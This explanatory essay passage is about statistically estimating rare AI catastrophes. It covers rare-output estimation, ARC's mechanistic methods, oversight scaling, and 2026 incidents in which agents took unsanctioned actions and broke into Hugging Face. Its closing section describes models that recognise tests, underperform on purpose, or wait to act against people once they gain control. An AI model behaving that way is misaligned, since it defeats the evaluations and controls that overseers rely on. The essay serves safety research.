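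Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also tested whether different standing instructions led a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 on questions where no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to such questions might not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

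Looking only at the worst query can also miss a danger. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%, even though no single query looks risky.

The forecasts cover deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, while companies process billions of queries a day. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but people trying to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail.

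### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study outputs so rare that random testing would probably never produce one. Using small language models, they estimate how often a random input makes a particular word or word fragment the model's top choice. The true probabilities lie between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

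One approach, importance sampling, makes a rare output more common in testing, then corrects the estimate to account for the change. Suppose a model gives the output only if the first two words of its input are a particular pair, and each word is chosen at random from 1,000. The true probability of the output is one in a million. A tester who suspects those two words can make each appear half the time, so a quarter of her inputs produce the output. Each of the two words is now 500 times as common as before, so she counts each success as 1/500 × 1/500, or 4 in a million. Her estimate is a quarter of that, which equals the true probability of one in a million.

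The weakness is that she has to find every pair of words that produces the output. If her search misses one, her estimate will almost certainly be too low.

Activation extrapolation estimates the chance of a rare output without needing an input that triggers it. The tester runs a network on ordinary inputs and records its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The tester then estimates the distribution of these activations and calculates how often they would fall in the range that produces the rare output. One version splits each set of activations into two parts, one of which pushes towards the rare output, and recombines parts from different inputs, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. This assumes that the two parts are independent, much as multiplying the failure rates of the three pumps assumed that the pumps fail independently.

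Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and that both beat random sampling. But before scoring the methods, they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities for a real failure. They also found that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often misses every triggering input and so gives an estimate of zero.

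How to rank the methods depends on which errors are worse. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, Wu and Hilton's measure of error is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite score, which is one reason the adjustment was needed. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

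They also propose a new method that searches for activations in levels, each closer to producing the rare output than the last. If one in ten activations passes each level, nine levels reach a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the recombination method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Wrongly assuming independence usually makes the model look too dangerous, whereas it made the plant in the pump example look too safe.

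*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a similar chain, with steps of increasingly severe behaviour, to models whose internals the tester can't see. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* devotes more of its samples to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare behaviour. Hellman's chain for nuclear war had no cases for its last links, but a tester can collect as many cases as she needs for each step of these chains, because testing can continue after a harmful answer.

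### Estimates from a network's internals

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to estimate, without waiting for a catastrophe, how often a model would cause one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that judges whether an output is catastrophic. Even with a perfect detector, random testing would be extremely slow if catastrophes were rare. ARC therefore wants to calculate the probability from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the network does.

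*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, says that such a "mechanistic" estimate must never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The example is the share of whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 540 do. Ordinary sampling would estimate 54% for all of them. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect 50% and treats each number as unrelated to the others. The 1,000 results then provide no information about the unchecked numbers, so the estimate rises only to about 50.000004%. It could be badly wrong if the reasoning behind the 50% is wrong, but not because the sample is unrepresentative.

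Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply this approach to a simple kind of neural network, the multilayer perceptron. In a common design, each unit adds up weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If the total follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs instead would typically give an answer that is off by about 0.06.

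Wu and colleagues extend such calculations to the whole network. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and work out, layer by layer, the values' averages, how much they vary, and how they vary together. They can also track quantities called cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computing but can make the estimate more accurate.

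For networks with n units in each layer, they prove that their best method reaches a given accuracy in time proportional to n, while sampling needs time proportional to n². The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and n is large enough. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

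The method has a larger advantage for rare events. With the computation needed to test 5,695 random inputs, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. Random testing with the same amount of computation would probably produce no such event, and for events that rare it does worse than guessing zero.

All these networks were untrained, with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the remaining task is to update the estimate after each step of training. That is much harder, because training can create patterns that the method ignores. ARC is also still working on random networks, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announces at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates.

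ARC plans to follow the whole of training because the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights hid a dangerous plan this way, there might be no feasible way to find it by studying them after training. The ARC researcher says the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. He thinks continued failure to produce one would be "a huge red flag".

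### From a harmful output to a catastrophe

The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on both how often a model gives harmful answers and how often those answers lead to disaster. Even a perfect estimate of the first would not be enough, because there is little or no data on the steps between a harmful answer and a disaster.

According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. An analyst could estimate the chance that alignment fails, that a takeover would then succeed, and that nobody prevents it beforehand, and multiply the three. If she considers anything from 10% to 90% reasonable for each step, the product ranges from 0.1% to 73%. Breaking the problem into steps shows where people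 disagree, but each number is still a judgement.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper by Max Tegmark and colleagues, proposes a way to measure one part of the chain of events leading to an AI catastrophe. It models the chance that oversight succeeds when weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, which supervise still stronger ones. Tegmark and colleagues suggest that experiments in more realistic settings could turn this into an estimate of the Compton constant, their name for the probability that a powerful AI system escapes human control.

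The name "Compton constant" refers to Arthur Compton's supposed limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, which Tegmark and colleagues give as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure that Pearl Buck reported. They call the story apocryphal but still write that the estimate made Compton support the first atomic test. Kent found that the limit is not based on any known calculation. A Compton constant for AI would be an improvement only if experiments supported it, and those experiments would involve systems that people could still control. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about extrapolating from those systems to one that might escape.

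The constant also covers only one attempt at oversight. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of keeping control through 100 attempts would be 37%. Tegmark and colleagues therefore want to measure how often such risks arise as well as how large each one is.

### What the incidents of 2026 can support

In two incidents in 2026, AI systems took real actions that nobody had approved, which is closer to what people fear than harmful answers are. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 15%.

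The rate applies to the models, tasks and level of access in those runs. It is weak evidence about a chatbot that can only write text, and different tasks might have given a much higher or lower rate. If several runs repeated the same task with the same model, the interval should be wider, because repeated runs provide less evidence than independent ones.

None of the 122 runs ended in catastrophe, which by the rule of three supports only an upper bound of about 2.5% per run. The ten unsanctioned actions give an even weaker bound on how often such an action becomes catastrophic, since ten harmless outcomes are compatible with a chance as high as 26%. As with other near misses, counting these actions can improve an estimate of how often the first step happens. Estimating how often that step leads to catastrophe would require examining what each action could have led to and what stopped it.

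In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Because the agents worked in the same test and coordinated with each other, this should not be counted as 700 separate failures, just as the three reactors at Fukushima should not be counted as three independent accidents.

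The incident proves that such a break-in is possible, but estimating its rate requires knowing how many comparable tests took place. One break-in among 100 independent tests would suggest a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%. One among 10,000 would suggest 0.01%. Even then, the rate would apply only to agents working on hacking tasks, which are more likely than most tasks to lead to a break-in.

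### Models that change, recognise tests or wait

Companies replace their models within months, so even a long record of safe use soon describes a system that few people still use. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day for six months without a catastrophe. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about one catastrophe per 60 billion queries. If the true rate were that high, even an identical successor handling as many queries over the next six months would cause an average of three catastrophes. Without good reason to think the new model is at least as safe, the old record is even weaker evidence, as Zhao and colleagues showed for autonomous vehicles.

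Tests of the new model may also mislead if it can tell that it is being tested. One commenter on *Irretrievability* warns that AI systems could deliberately perform badly in tests or behave well only to get through training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it believes that nobody is watching, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 0.05% of tests, so there is a 61% chance that 1,000 tests reveal nothing. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all however dangerous it is, so a perfect result is no better evidence of safety than the clean history of a machine that a seller chose because it had survived.

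Running more tests of the same kind won't solve this. Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from real use, but they also need to know how often the model still recognises them. If they knew that the model in the example recognised 95% of tests, they could multiply the observed failure rate by 20. With no failures in 1,000 tests, their upper bound would then be 6% instead of 0.3%.

An estimate from the model's internals could avoid the problem because it wouldn't assume that the model behaves similarly inside and outside the test. The ARC researcher accepts ordinary sampling for learning what people ask a model, but not for learning how the model behaves. Training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data that way. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post hopes that such methods could reveal an otherwise fatal failure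 before it was too late, making it an ordinary one.

Deliberate failures are also hard to forecast because they may not occur at random with a stable probability. Suppose a model would act against people only after it gained control of a particular computer system, which testers never let it have. Its chance of acting against people would be zero in every test, so Jones and colleagues' method would have no upward trend to extrapolate. Once the model gained control, the chance may jump to nearly 100%. A model with no such plan would produce the same test results.

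Running more copies of the model wouldn't average out this risk either, because all of them may act on the same plan. If people think there is a 5% chance that a model has such a plan, and its opportunity is certain to come, the risk is 5% whether the company runs one copy or a million. To lower that 5%, people would need evidence about what the model would do when the opportunity came. Earlier safe answers can't provide that evidence, however many there are, if the model was waiting.
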